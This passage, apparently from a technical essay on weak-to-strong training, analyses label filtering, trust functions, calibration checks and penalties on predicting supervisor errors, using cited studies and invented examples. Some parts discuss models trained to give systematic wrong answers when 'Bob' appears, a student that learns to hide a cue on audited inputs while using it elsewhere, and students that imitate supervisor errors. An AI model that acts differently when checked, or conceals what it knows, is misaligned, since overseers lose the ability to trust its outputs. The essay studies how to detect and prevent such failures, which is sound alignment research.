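| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Ceiling model trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Ceiling that also counts what the supervisor knows | 89.2% |

With the usual ceiling, the PGR is (82.5 − 79.2) / (86.3 − 79.2), or 46%. With the higher one it is 33%.

A ceiling model also needs many true labels to train on. A copy of the student trained on only a few hundred may fall well short of what the student could do, which would inflate the PGR. A developer with so few true labels can still compare the student with an untouched copy and with one trained on weak labels without the penalty, since both comparisons need true labels only for testing.

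High scores may not carry over to other data. Wen and colleagues' agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on comparisons of chatbot replies, where the best of four existing methods had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning by hand. When the researchers applied one of the agents' leading methods to production data and a larger model, accuracy rose by only half a point, which was within the noise. Their coding test includes programs for harder problems than those in the training data. An error penalty also needs this kind of test, because if it has removed features needed for hard inputs, the damage may be greatest on inputs harder than any in the training set.

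### Checking calibration in each difficulty group

A student's confidence can be miscalibrated even when its answers are correct. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that calibration has received little attention in this setting. The developer should compare average confidence with true accuracy separately for easy and hard inputs, because overconfidence on one group can cancel out underconfidence on the other.

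In the invented example, the student that reports 94% confidence everywhere looks perfectly calibrated on average, but it is 4 points overconfident on hard inputs and 4 points underconfident on easy ones. If the penalty has also removed the student's features, the student might report 79% everywhere, which matches its overall accuracy but is 19 points too high on hard inputs. With 200 trusted labels in the hard group, the 19-point error is easy to detect, but the 4-point error is about as large as the margin of error.

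Weak labels are no better for testing a student's confidence than for testing its answers. If a student with all its features has learned how often the weak labels match its answers on hard inputs, it would report about 58% confidence on those inputs. It would look well calibrated on held-out weak labels, yet 90% of its answers would be right. A reviewer who checked every answer with less than 70% confidence would spend most of their time on correct answers.

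## Training only on labels that are probably right

A developer can try to keep the supervisor's mistakes out of the training data by estimating how likely each weak label is to be right and training only on those with the highest estimates. An error penalty acts on the student after the mistakes have entered the data. With filtering, features that help the student solve hard inputs stay in the network, because nothing in the training loss rewards removing them.

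Because supervisor errors are entangled with difficulty, selecting inputs whose labels are probably right also removes more of the hard ones. In the invented example, the supervisor mislabels 25 of the 500 easy inputs and 200 of the 500 hard ones. A perfect filter would keep 475 easy inputs and 300 hard ones, so the hard share of the training set would fall from 50% to 39%. A filter that can detect only difficulty would drop the hard inputs first. If it dropped all of them, 95% of the remaining labels would be right, but the student would train on no hard inputs.

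The shift is larger when the supervisor is weaker. The 32-layer base model described earlier solves 65.1% of MATH problems at level 1 and 10.4% at level 5. In a dataset with equally many problems at each level, keeping only this model's correct labels would cut the level-5 share from 20% to 6% and the average level from 3 to 2.2. The remaining level-5 problems would probably also be the easier ones at that level, since the supervisor could solve them.

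### Keeping the answers that a supervisor repeats

Shi and colleagues measured how such a filter affects a student's accuracy on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In one pair, the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 supervised the 70-billion-parameter base model. In a second pair, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters supervised one with 67 billion.

The supervisor wrote ten solutions to each question, with some randomness so that they could differ. The most common final answer became the weak label, and its confidence was the share of solutions that reached it. The filter kept a question only if this share met a threshold. The student then trained on the supervisor's worked solutions. The reasoning steps mattered, because a student trained only on final answers to GSM8K scored 13.6%, below its supervisor's 14.6%.

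As the threshold rose, a larger share of the remaining labels was right, but the questions became easier. On MATH, the average difficulty level fell from 3.48 to 2.66. Some topics also became rarer, such as counting and probability, which fell from 10.8% of the questions before filtering to 4.3% after the strictest filter. The student's accuracy first rose with the threshold and then fell.

| Agreement required among the ten solutions | Llama 3 on GSM8K | Llama 3 on MATH | DeepSeek on MATH |
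|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 75.2% | 27.2% | 16.8% |
| 30% | 79.4% | 27.2% | 21.2% |
| 50% | 79.0% | 30.0% | 17.6% |
| 70% | 80.3% | 34.4% | 16.4% |
| 90% | 80.1% | 32.6% | 12.0% |
| 100% | 78.2% | 22.6% | not reported |
| *Supervisor* | 74.8% | 23.8% | 11.4% |
| *Strong ceiling* | 80.4% | 33.2% | 19.6% |

On GSM8K, every filter helped, and the exact threshold mattered little. On MATH, the Llama student gained seven points at a threshold of 70% but lost nearly twelve when the filter required unanimous answers, which left it below its supervisor. The DeepSeek supervisor was much weaker, and its student did best at 30%. That student scored lower with any threshold of 60% or more than with no filter. A developer therefore cannot assume that a threshold chosen for one supervisor will suit another.

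Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of hard and varied questions. This is plausible, but a stricter filter also leaves fewer questions, and they did not compare the filtered sets with random subsets of the same size. They also did not report the student's accuracy by difficulty level, so their results don't show whether the drop in accuracy was concentrated on hard problems.

Filtering by agreement among ten solutions also tends to keep systematic errors, which students learn most easily. If the supervisor misreads a certain phrase the same way each time, all ten solutions give the same wrong answer, and the label passes even the strictest filter. Random errors make the ten answers differ, so the filter tends to remove them, although a student could have averaged them out.

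### Letting the student answer the discarded questions

After training on the filtered labels, the student is usually better than its supervisor, so it may be able to answer some of the questions that the filter discarded. In a second stage, Shi and colleagues had the fine-tuned student write several solutions to each discarded question and applied the consistency rule again. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the student on the first training set plus the questions that passed. This brought back some of the missing hard questions and rare topics.

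| Llama 3 | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K PGR | MATH accuracy | MATH PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weak labels | 75.2% | 7.2% | 27.2% | 36.2% |
| Best result after the first stage | 80.3% | 98.6% | 34.4% | 112.8% |
| Best result after both stages | 81.5% | 120.5% | 35.2% | 121.3% |

The PGR overstates the effect of the second stage. On GSM8K, the supervisor and the ceiling are only 5.6 points apart, so a 1.2-point gain in accuracy adds 22 points of PGR. On MATH, the gain was 0.8 points, or four of the 500 test problems, and the margin of error at this accuracy is about four points either way.

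The second stage also helped less consistently than the best results suggest. On GSM8K, Shi and colleagues tried 16 combinations of thresholds for the two stages, and the second stage improved on the first in all 16. On MATH, it did so in only 4 of 15. A likely reason is that after the first stage the student still got about two thirds of the MATH test wrong, and probably a larger share of the discarded questions, which are harder. Relabelling those questions adds hard inputs to the training data, but also new errors made by the student.

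The second filter is necessary. With a first-stage threshold of 50% on GSM8K, the student scored 79.0% after one stage. Adding the relabelled questions raised the score to 80.9% with the filter and lowered it to 78.3% without it.

These are the best scores among many settings, and the best were chosen using the test set, so luck probably inflates them. A larger test supports this, as the PGR of the best DeepSeek student after both stages fell from 127% on 500 MATH problems to 107% on 5,000, which still matches the ceiling. Gains were also much smaller on tasks with a fixed set of answers, where the filter used the supervisor's probabilities instead of repeated solutions. The two stages together added about one point at most on SciQ, the PAWS question pairs and a set of ethical judgements.

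### Reading reliability from the supervisor's activations

A filter needs a signal that still works when the supervisor is consistently wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues looked for one in the supervisor's activations. Their trust function is a small neural network that takes the last-layer activations at the last token of the supervisor's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. They train it on a labelled dataset in the same format as the target task. The developer then uses it to score the weak labels on the unlabelled inputs and trains the student on the highest-scoring ones.

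The table gives its AUROC for each task.

| Task and supervisor | AUROC | Share of kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.92 | 98% |
| Olympiad mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.83 | 69% |
| MATH, Gemma3-1B | 0.84 | 95% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.91 | 95% |

The first row, an average over five benchmarks, may be too high because the trust function may have trained on some of the questions it later judged. It learned from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and scored 0.998 on ARC-Challenge and 1.000 on OpenBookQA. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe the MMLU training data as about 100,000 questions, and the MMLU training file of that size includes questions from other datasets, such as ARC and OpenBookQA. The trust function's scores on SciQ (0.85) and SocialIQA (0.76), a benchmark about social situations, are probably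 a better guide to new data.

Students trained on the selected labels did about as well as students trained on the same number of true labels, with one clear exception. Recovery here is (student − untouched student) / (student trained on true labels − untouched student).

| Task, supervisor and student | Untouched student | All weak labels equally likely to be used | Labels chosen by the trust function | True labels | Recovery with the trust function |
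|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% | 101% |
| AIME, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% | 91% |
| MATH, Gemma3 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 89% |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 110% |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% | 76% |

AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for school students. The MATH row gives the strongest evidence for selection, because the student got worse after training on randomly chosen weak labels but gained five points after training on the 500 labels with the highest trust scores. In the other rows, random weak labels already recovered most of the gap. In the last row, selection left a large shortfall. The true-label student in each row trained on no more examples than the others, so the ceiling might be higher for a developer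 with plentiful true labels.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues used an engine to check the kept chess moves that the dataset marks as wrong, and found that many were at least as strong as the official solution. When they replaced the supervisor's moves with the official ones on the same puzzles, the 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy fell slightly, from 44.1% to 43.6%.

The first practical drawback of a trust function is that it needs labelled examples. On chess, its AUROC rose from 0.76 with 100 labelled examples to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The labels can come from a similar task for which the developer has plenty, but that task must have the same format. A trust function trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance, compared with 0.82 when it was trained on questions from the same benchmark. A developer who has only multiple-choice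 labels therefore shouldn't expect the trust function to work on long written proofs, for example.

### What an easier training set costs

Trust functions are biased toward easy inputs even more strongly than the consistency filter is. The next table shows which of 2,749 olympiad problems the trust function kept when Qwen3-1.7B was the supervisor. The difficulty ratings came with the dataset.

| Difficulty rating | Problems available | Problems kept | Kept labels that are right |
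|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 80% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 67% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 19% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 21% |

Two thirds of the available problems have a difficulty rating of 4 or more, but only 51 of these 1,847 problems passed the trust filter, and only about ten of the 51 had a right label. So on hard problems, even the labels that the trust function rated most highly were mostly wrong. Much of its AUROC of 0.83 may come from telling easy problems from hard ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report the AUROC by dataset and not by difficulty level, so we don't know how much.

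There is only indirect evidence on whether training only on labels that are probably right hurts the student on hard inputs, because no student's accuracy was split by difficulty. The AIME result is encouraging, since the whole test is hard and a student trained mostly on the easiest olympiad problems still came within a point of one trained on true labels. This may be partly because pretraining had already given the student most of the ability it needed, and training on the labels only had to bring it out.

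Chess allows a more direct test because every puzzle has a difficulty rating. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a control set with the same mix of ratings as the trust function's selection, but chose the puzzles at random within each rating band. Any difference between this set and a plain random one should come from the difficulty mix.

| Training set of supervisor-labelled chess puzzles | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
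|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random puzzles with the easier mix | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Trust function's choice | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |

The easier mix raised the scores of the two smaller students by 2.7 points each and lowered those of the two larger ones by 1.0 and 2.2 points. These differences are small, but worse results for larger students are a problem for weak-to-strong training, which aims to use the abilities of students much stronger than their supervisors. The trust function more than made up for the loss, probably because its labels were cleaner.

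When the students learned the official solutions instead, the selected puzzles were not consistently better training data than the same number of random ones. Accuracy was 1.8 points higher with the selected puzzles for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and 3.7 points higher for the 14-billion-parameter one, but about a point lower for the two students of intermediate size. Selecting easy puzzles therefore did little harm to average accuracy. But accuracy on the hardest puzzles can fall while the average holds steady, so a developer who uses a trust function should check for this with the four-cell table described above.

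The developer can also reach harder inputs in steps. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a chain of chess students, each of which supervised the next larger one. The last student, with 14 billion parameters, reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest supervisor. As in Shi and colleagues' second stage, a better labeller makes more of the hard inputs usable.

### Choosing how much to keep

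In most of their experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues fixed the number of kept labels in advance. For the knowledge questions, they set it to the number of weak labels that were right, up to 2,000, which takes true labels to calculate. A developer who lacks them needs another way to choose the cut-off, and they suggest one that uses a small labelled sample. For each possible cut-off, count the n labels in the sample that would pass and the share r that are wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then gives a bound that the true error rate exceeds with probability at most δ:

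bound = r + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The developer picks the cut-off that keeps the most labels while the bound stays below a target. With 3,000 labelled chess puzzles, δ = 0.1 and a target of 10%, this rule kept 16.1% of the unlabelled puzzles, and their real error rate was below the target. But the guarantee holds only for a single cut-off chosen in advance. After a correction for having tried 3,000 cut-offs, the lowest bound was about 15%, so no cut-off met the target. A developer can avoid this problem by testing fewer cut-offs, or by choosing one on half of the sample and checking it on the other half.

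This rule limits the average error rate, so it guarantees little about hard inputs. In the invented example, a developer could meet the 10% target by keeping all the easy inputs, 5% of which have wrong labels, and none of the hard ones. Applying the rule to each difficulty group would prevent this, but it takes many labels. Even if every passing label in the sample were right, a group would need at least 116 of them for its bound to fall below 10%.

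Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to rank the labels within each difficulty group and keep a fixed share of each group. If a filter passes 80% of the right labels and 20% of the wrong ones in both groups of the invented example, it keeps 280 hard inputs, 240 of them with right labels, so the accuracy of the hard labels rises from 60% to 86%. Hard inputs then make up 42% of the training set, more than a perfect filter without groups would leave. The method works only if the filter can tell right labels from wrong ones among equally hard inputs. If its scores reflect only difficulty, ranking within a group amounts to choosing at random, and 40% of the hard labels kept will still be wrong.

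### When filtering changes the mix of inputs

Filtering also changes the proportions of different kinds of input, and theory suggests that this can matter even when the labels are no worse. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies data with a majority and a minority group. In its example of photos of cows, which usually stand on grass, and camels, which usually stand on sand, the minority group is the animals on the unusual background. The minority's share is s in the supervisor's training data, which has true labels, u in the student's training data, which has weak labels, and t in the test data.

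Their analysis covers linear models on fixed features. The student's gain is the supervisor's squared error minus the student's. In the simplest case, the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and weak labels are plentiful. The gain is then proportional to

G + D × [(t − s)² − (u − s)²]

where G is the number of dimensions that the supervisor uses to represent the groups, and D measures how far apart the groups lie in that representation. The only term the developer controls through the student's data is (u − s)², the squared mismatch between the two minority shares. The gain is largest when the student's data have the same mix as the supervisor's.

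A student that represents the groups differently learns roughly the supervisor's average error over the student's own data. That average is smallest when the student's data has the same mix of groups as the supervisor's training data, because regression predictions are most reliable near the average of the training data.

Suppose G is 1, D is 20, the supervisor was trained on data with a 40% minority, and the test is balanced. If the student's data also have a 40% minority, the formula gives 1 + 20 × 0.01 = 1.2. If the student's data have a 10% minority, it gives 1 + 20 × (0.01 − 0.09) = −0.6, so the student is worse than its supervisor no matter how many weak labels it gets.

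Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with ten pairs of pretrained models, training only the final layer. One dataset, Waterbirds, pairs birds with water or land backgrounds. When the supervisor had learned from heavily unbalanced data, giving the student more balanced data reduced its gain in seven to nine of the ten pairs on each dataset. Balancing the groups is a standard remedy for spurious cues, but it can fail here because the supervisor labels the extra minority inputs badly.

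Their remedy is also a form of selection, but it uses the student's confidence. They train the student on all the weak labels, keep the inputs on which it is now most confident, and train it again on that subset with a more forgiving loss:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, and q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes the ordinary log loss. For larger q, each label's gradient is p^q times what it would be under log loss. With q = 0.7, a label to which the student gives a probability of 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, and one to which it gives 0.1 keeps only 20%. The student therefore learns less from labels to which it gives a low probability.

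Retraining raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4% on a set of face photos to 12% on ImageNet-9, a set of everyday objects with altered backgrounds. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group improved by 21% in relative terms, and the method did better than the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which rewards the student for its own confident answers. Liu and colleagues chose the subset size and q by trying several values, so a developer would need trusted labels to do the same.

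When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data and the student's data were balanced, the confident subset came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all of its labels were right. Discarding the minority examples brought the group proportions in the student's data closer to those in the supervisor's, as the theory recommends, and the student still improved on the minority group.

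The result does not show that a developer can discard hard inputs in the same way, because the groups in this work differ in a spurious attribute, such as the background, rather than in difficulty. In the theory, the features that determine the answer work identically in both groups, so a student can learn from cows on grass everything it needs to recognise a cow on sand. The theory also assumes that both models can represent the true answer perfectly and that the supervisor errs only because it saw a limited number of noisy labels. A hard mathematics problem, however, may need steps that no easy problem requires, and a weak supervisor may be unable to take them at all. The result applies best to supervisor errors that come from a cue like prompt length. For difficulty, it gives a reason to check how a filter changes the mix of easy and hard inputs, but no formula for the loss.

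### Training on easy inputs alone

The most extreme form of selection drops every weak label on a hard input. The student then trains only on easy inputs, whose labels people can check, and the developer relies on it to generalize to hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) provided much of the early support for this approach. Hase and colleagues trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, using several measures of difficulty, including school grade. These models often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Hase and colleagues argue that easy data can be the better choice, because labels for hard data cost more and contain more mistakes.

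In another early test, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes to find the true answer from the models' activations, using contexts in which the models were truthful. The best probe closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those in its training data. This suggests that a model can represent the right answer to a hard question much as it does for an easy one, even when it outputs something else. But the researchers had deliberately trained the models to make these errors in response to a single word.

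Correct labels may not be enough. When the labels contain no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator of Christiano and colleagues have the same training loss. A perfect filter creates this situation. It removes the incentive to imitate the supervisor, but it also removes every input on which imitation and truth would give different answers. Whether the student learns to imitate the supervisor or to report the truth then depends on which is easier for it to learn. The same holds for any cue that matches the truth on easy inputs.

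### When another feature stands out more than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the effect of such a competing feature. They compared methods that use easy labelled data with unsupervised methods, which use no labels and look for a true-or-false distinction in the model's own predictions or activations. For the easy-to-hard method, they trained a linear probe on simple number comparisons and applied it to harder tasks. They used Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

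In one test, each GSM8K question came with a right and a wrong solution, and the researchers altered one at random. They had a character in the prompt agree with it, added extra punctuation, or changed its tense. These changes were unrelated to which solution was right, yet the more noticeable ones made the methods much worse at picking the right solution.

In a second test, the competing features occurred naturally. Statements from a fact-checking website differ in accuracy and in political leaning, and online comments differ in toxicity and in other kinds of incivility. The prompt clearly stated which property to judge, but most methods sorted statements by political leaning and comments by toxicity regardless.

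The shell-command test required methods to separate harmful sequences of computer commands from safe ones by ranking them. The training set was 50%, 99% or 100% safe examples. The unsupervised methods did poorly even on the balanced set, partly because of features such as answer length, and often got worse as the share of harmful examples fell. The easy-to-hard probe does not use that training set, so its score could not change with the balance.

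Filtering weak labels can create the same imbalance. In *FinVeriQA*, the 12-billion-parameter model missed most requests for advice. A filter that kept all its correct labels and no others would cut the share of such requests from 13% to 5%, leaving only the ones that were easy to spot. Canavan and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on filtered labels, so their results only suggest a risk. A developer can easily check for the imbalance by comparing each class's share before and after filtering.

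In a third test, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions middling scores. Many methods scored the opinions at least as confidently as the mathematics, and one treated the typically liberal answers as correct. A filter based on such scores would keep labels for questions that have no right answer, and presumably some for questions that are too hard for the model.

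The researchers also tried two remedies. The first was to train a probe on the easy labels and the unlabelled hard data together, so that the labels could steer it away from the wrong feature. The second was to combine several unsupervised probes, in the hope that one of them tracked the truth. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably. For example, a combination of probes avoided tracking political leaning on the fact-checking statements but failed on the comments.

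These results come from probes and prompts in which the model judged each statement without first reasoning in writing. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, notes that the tests did not cover fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method. Comparisons of numbers are also very different from political statements, and a student fine-tuned on easy examples of the actual task might do better. The same account warns that such failures can go unnoticed, because developers would use these methods where they have no true labels to test against. A developer who trains only on easy inputs therefore still needs some trusted labels on hard ones. The most useful labels are for inputs the supervisor gets wrong, because only those can distinguish a student that answers correctly from one that imitates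 the supervisor.

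## Penalising error prediction among inputs of equal difficulty

Filtering doesn't change the student's features, but it leaves fewer hard inputs to train on. A plain penalty on predicting the supervisor's errors keeps every input, but it pushes the student to discard information about difficulty. A conditional penalty compares only inputs of equal difficulty, so the student can still represent that an input is hard but is penalised for predicting which of two equally hard inputs the supervisor got wrong.

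### The formula and two ways to compute it

Let D be an input's difficulty group, E whether its weak label is wrong, and Z what the adversary sees of the student, such as the features at one layer. The objective is

total loss = loss on the weak labels + λ × I(Z; E | D)

I(Z; E | D) = H(E | D) − H(E | Z, D)

H(E | D) is the adversary's uncertainty about errors when its only input is the difficulty group, and H(E | Z, D) is its uncertainty when it also receives Z from the student. Information in Z about the difficulty group adds nothing to the penalty, because the adversary already receives that group as input.

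In the invented example with 1,000 inputs, knowing only an input's difficulty group leaves 0.629 bits of uncertainty about whether the supervisor mislabelled it. The supervisor's mistakes are random within each group, so no feature of the input can reduce that uncertainty further, and the penalty is zero. The student keeps the feature that solves hard inputs and remains 94% accurate, whereas the plain penalty reduced its accuracy to 79%.

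The most direct way to compute the penalty is to give the adversary the difficulty group along with the student's features. The other way is to reweight the trusted inputs until the error rate is the same in every group:

weight = (share of all labels that are right) / (share of this group's labels that are right)

Mislabelled inputs get the same ratio with "wrong" in place of "right".

| Inputs | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
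|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, weak label right | 475 | 0.82 | 387.5 |
| Easy, weak label wrong | 25 | 4.50 | 112.5 |
| Hard, weak label right | 300 | 1.29 | 387.5 |
| Hard, weak label wrong | 200 | 0.56 | 112.5 |

After weighting, 22.5% of the labels are wrong in both groups, so difficulty no longer helps an ordinary adversary predict errors. The weights should apply only to the penalty, because in the loss on weak labels they would make each wrong easy label count 4.5 times. Weighting also adds noise, since the 500 weighted easy inputs are about as informative as 304 unweighted ones. With either method, a linear adversary needs separate parameters for each group, or it will miss a cue that signals a wrong label on hard inputs and a right one on easy inputs.

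### When a cue and the truth together reveal every error

The conditional penalty matters only if something predicts errors within a group. Suppose that on hard inputs the supervisor follows a misleading cue, answering "yes" whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase and "no" otherwise. If this gives the right answer on 60% of the hard inputs whose true answer is "yes" and 60% of those whose true answer is "no", the supervisor's error rate on hard inputs is still 40%.

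A weak label on a hard input is now wrong exactly when the cue and the truth disagree. Neither predicts errors alone, because 40% of the labels are wrong for each value of the cue and for each true answer, but together they identify every error. A student whose features contain both incurs the full penalty, which it can avoid by dropping either one. The table gives the losses in bits per hard input.

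| What the student's features contain | Loss on weak labels | Penalty | Accuracy on hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue only | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| The truth only | 0.97 | 0 | 100% |
| Both, with answers that follow the cue | 0 | 0.97λ | 60% |
| Neither | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |

The student that keeps only the cue has the lowest total loss for every λ above zero. The order of the total losses is the same if the student is right about the truth only 90% of the time, although the penalty for keeping both the cue and the truth is then 0.51λ.

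This outcome is worse than having no penalty. Without one, a student whose features carry both the truth and the cue does as well in training as one whose features carry only the cue, so training doesn't push the truth out. A probe might then recover it, as Mallen and colleagues did with models they had trained to make errors. With the penalty, a probe can't recover the truth, yet the adversary's failure to predict errors makes the training look successful. If the student is 98% accurate on easy inputs, its overall accuracy is 79%, the same as for the student that lost its features to the plain penalty. Only the four-cell table distinguishes the two, because it shows that this student imitates the supervisor on hard inputs.

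If the supervisor follows the cue only part of the time, the student gets some reward for keeping the truth, so with a small λ it may keep both the truth and the cue. A large λ still removes the truth as long as the cue predicts the weak labels better than the truth does.

### What would keep the truth instead

Giving the adversary the true answer Y as well reverses the result. The penalty becomes I(Z; E | D, Y). The adversary can now compare Y with the cue, so a student that carries the cue incurs a penalty of 0.97λ, while a student that carries only the truth incurs none. The second student still loses 0.97 bits on the weak labels, so training favours it once λ exceeds 1. But the penalty covers only a few hundred trusted inputs. The student may learn to hide the cue on those and use it elsewhere, and only a separate trusted test set would reveal this.

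The developer could instead add trusted labels to the student's own training. If the adversary lacks the true answer and λ is large enough that the student can learn either the true answers or the weak labels but not both, it learns the true answers only if trusted labels carry more than half of the total weight on hard inputs. With 500 weak labels and 100 trusted ones, each trusted label would have to count more than five times as much as a weak one.

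A third option is to hide the cue itself, if the developer knows what it is. The obvious version also fails. The cue matches the truth 60% of the time, so an adversary can get 0.03 bits about the cue from the truth alone. Using the truth also lowers the student's loss on weak labels by only 0.03 bits, from 1.00 to 0.97. The student therefore keeps the cue when λ is below 1, and drops the truth as well when λ is above 1. To avoid this, the developer must either give the adversary the true answer here too or reweight the trusted inputs until the cue and the truth are unrelated.

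### What research on shortcuts recommends

Research on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere, has studied this last problem with true labels. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, weight each example by

P(label) × P(cue) / P(label and cue together)

which makes the label and the cue independent. They then penalise any difference between the distributions of the student's features with and without the cue. They prove that the same penalty without weights costs accuracy, because the label itself depends on the cue in the unweighted data.

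They tested this on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. In the training data, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. The table gives the AUROC on test data with the same imbalance and on data where sex did not predict pneumonia.

| Training method | Same imbalance | No link between sex and pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
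| Penalty without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty within each true class, without weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The penalty within each true class is sound in theory, but Makar and colleagues suspect it did worse because it splits each small training batch by class, which makes the estimates unstable. A penalty that compares inputs of the same difficulty and the same true answer splits the batch further. In the invented example, a batch of 64 trusted inputs would contain on average fewer than one mislabelled easy input per class. Weighting is probably the safer choice when trusted labels are scarce.

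The weights exist only if every combination of label and cue occurs in the data. When a supervisor always follows the cue, its weak labels always match the cue, so the developer has to compute the weights from true labels.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, use similar weights but allow the cue to be something complex, such as the border of an image. On photos of birds, their method lowered accuracy from 91% to 85% on data like the training data, and raised it from 66% to 83% when the link between bird and background was reversed. On X-rays from two hospital datasets, the loss was larger relative to the gain, with accuracy falling from 89% to 75% in the first case and rising from 37% to 61% in the second.

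They also describe a problem similar to the one above, which arises when the penalty only forbids the cue from adding information about the label once the features are known. Training can then get stuck on features that depend on the cue alone, because adding a little information about the label raises the penalty more than it lowers the loss. Their remedy is to penalise the features directly for carrying information about the cue. With true labels, features that carry only the cue are a poor solution that training may fail to leave, but they are the best solution available when weak labels follow the cue.

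Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that whether to compare inputs within each true class depends on how the data came about. In MNLI, annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label shaped the text and the penalty should compare inputs within each class. When readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the text shapes the label. If an outside factor, such as the type of product, links the cue to the votes, the penalty should compare all inputs at once. Veitch and colleagues found that the wrong choice could make results worse. On MNLI, the within-class penalty greatly raised accuracy on the worst group while slightly lowering overall accuracy, and the other penalty did not help.

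In all three works, the cue to be hidden, such as a phrase or a background, helps produce the input. A supervisor error arises later, when the supervisor reads the input. The theory therefore supports hiding a cue from the student, but it doesn't guarantee that hiding the errors themselves will work.

Hiding one cue may also make a model rely more on another. Khani and Liang found that removing hair colour from the lipstick classifier made it less robust to earrings. If a supervisor relies on several cues, a developer who hides only the most obvious one could face the same problem.

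### Cues that the right answer depends on

Some cues mislead a supervisor only because it relies on them alone. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities to distinguish these from irrelevant cues. The probability of necessity is how often the true label would change if the cue were different. The probability of sufficiency is how often adding the cue would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model can ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction but not sufficient, since its effect depends on the rest of the sentence.

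Joshi and colleagues compared an irrelevant cue with a necessary one on MNLI, using RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The irrelevant cue was a pair of exclamation marks, which they added to a quarter of the examples, mostly neutral ones. The necessary cue was word overlap. They removed each cue from the model's features by repeatedly deleting the directions from which a linear classifier could predict it. Removing the exclamation marks had no significant effect on accuracy. Removing word overlap sharply lowered accuracy on the examples that contradict the cue, which are the ones debiasing is supposed to help. They explain that a necessary cue combines with other words to form features such as a double negation, which are lost when the cue is removed.

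Balancing the data was gentler but did not solve the problem. A model trained only on pairs with high word overlap, balanced so that overlap did not predict the label, did poorly on low-overlap pairs. Classifying those pairs may require knowledge of the world rather than of synonyms.

A student needs to use carried digits when it multiplies, but prompt length is usually irrelevant. When it is unclear whether the student needs a cue, a developer can edit the cue in a sample of trusted inputs and ask someone to answer the edited versions. If the true answer often changes, the student needs the cue and no penalty should remove it. A probe cannot replace this check, because it can detect a cue even when the model uses it properly. For example, word overlap was as easy to read from RoBERTa's features after debiasing as before, because the model used it properly as part of other features.

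If the cue is irrelevant, the developer can also change the input instead of the features. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to set the cue to a chosen value and keep the rest of the text. For example, when the task is to predict someone's occupation from a biography, the language model changes only the names and pronouns that reveal gender. This method requires knowing the cue in advance, and it would change the correct answer if the cue were necessary.

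### Groups with almost no correct labels, and poor difficulty scores

If the supervisor gets every input in a difficulty group wrong, difficulty alone determines its errors there, so the conditional penalty is zero whatever the student does. The student can then imitate the supervisor without penalty on the inputs where imitation does the most harm. Reweighting also fails, because the group has no correctly labelled inputs to weight.

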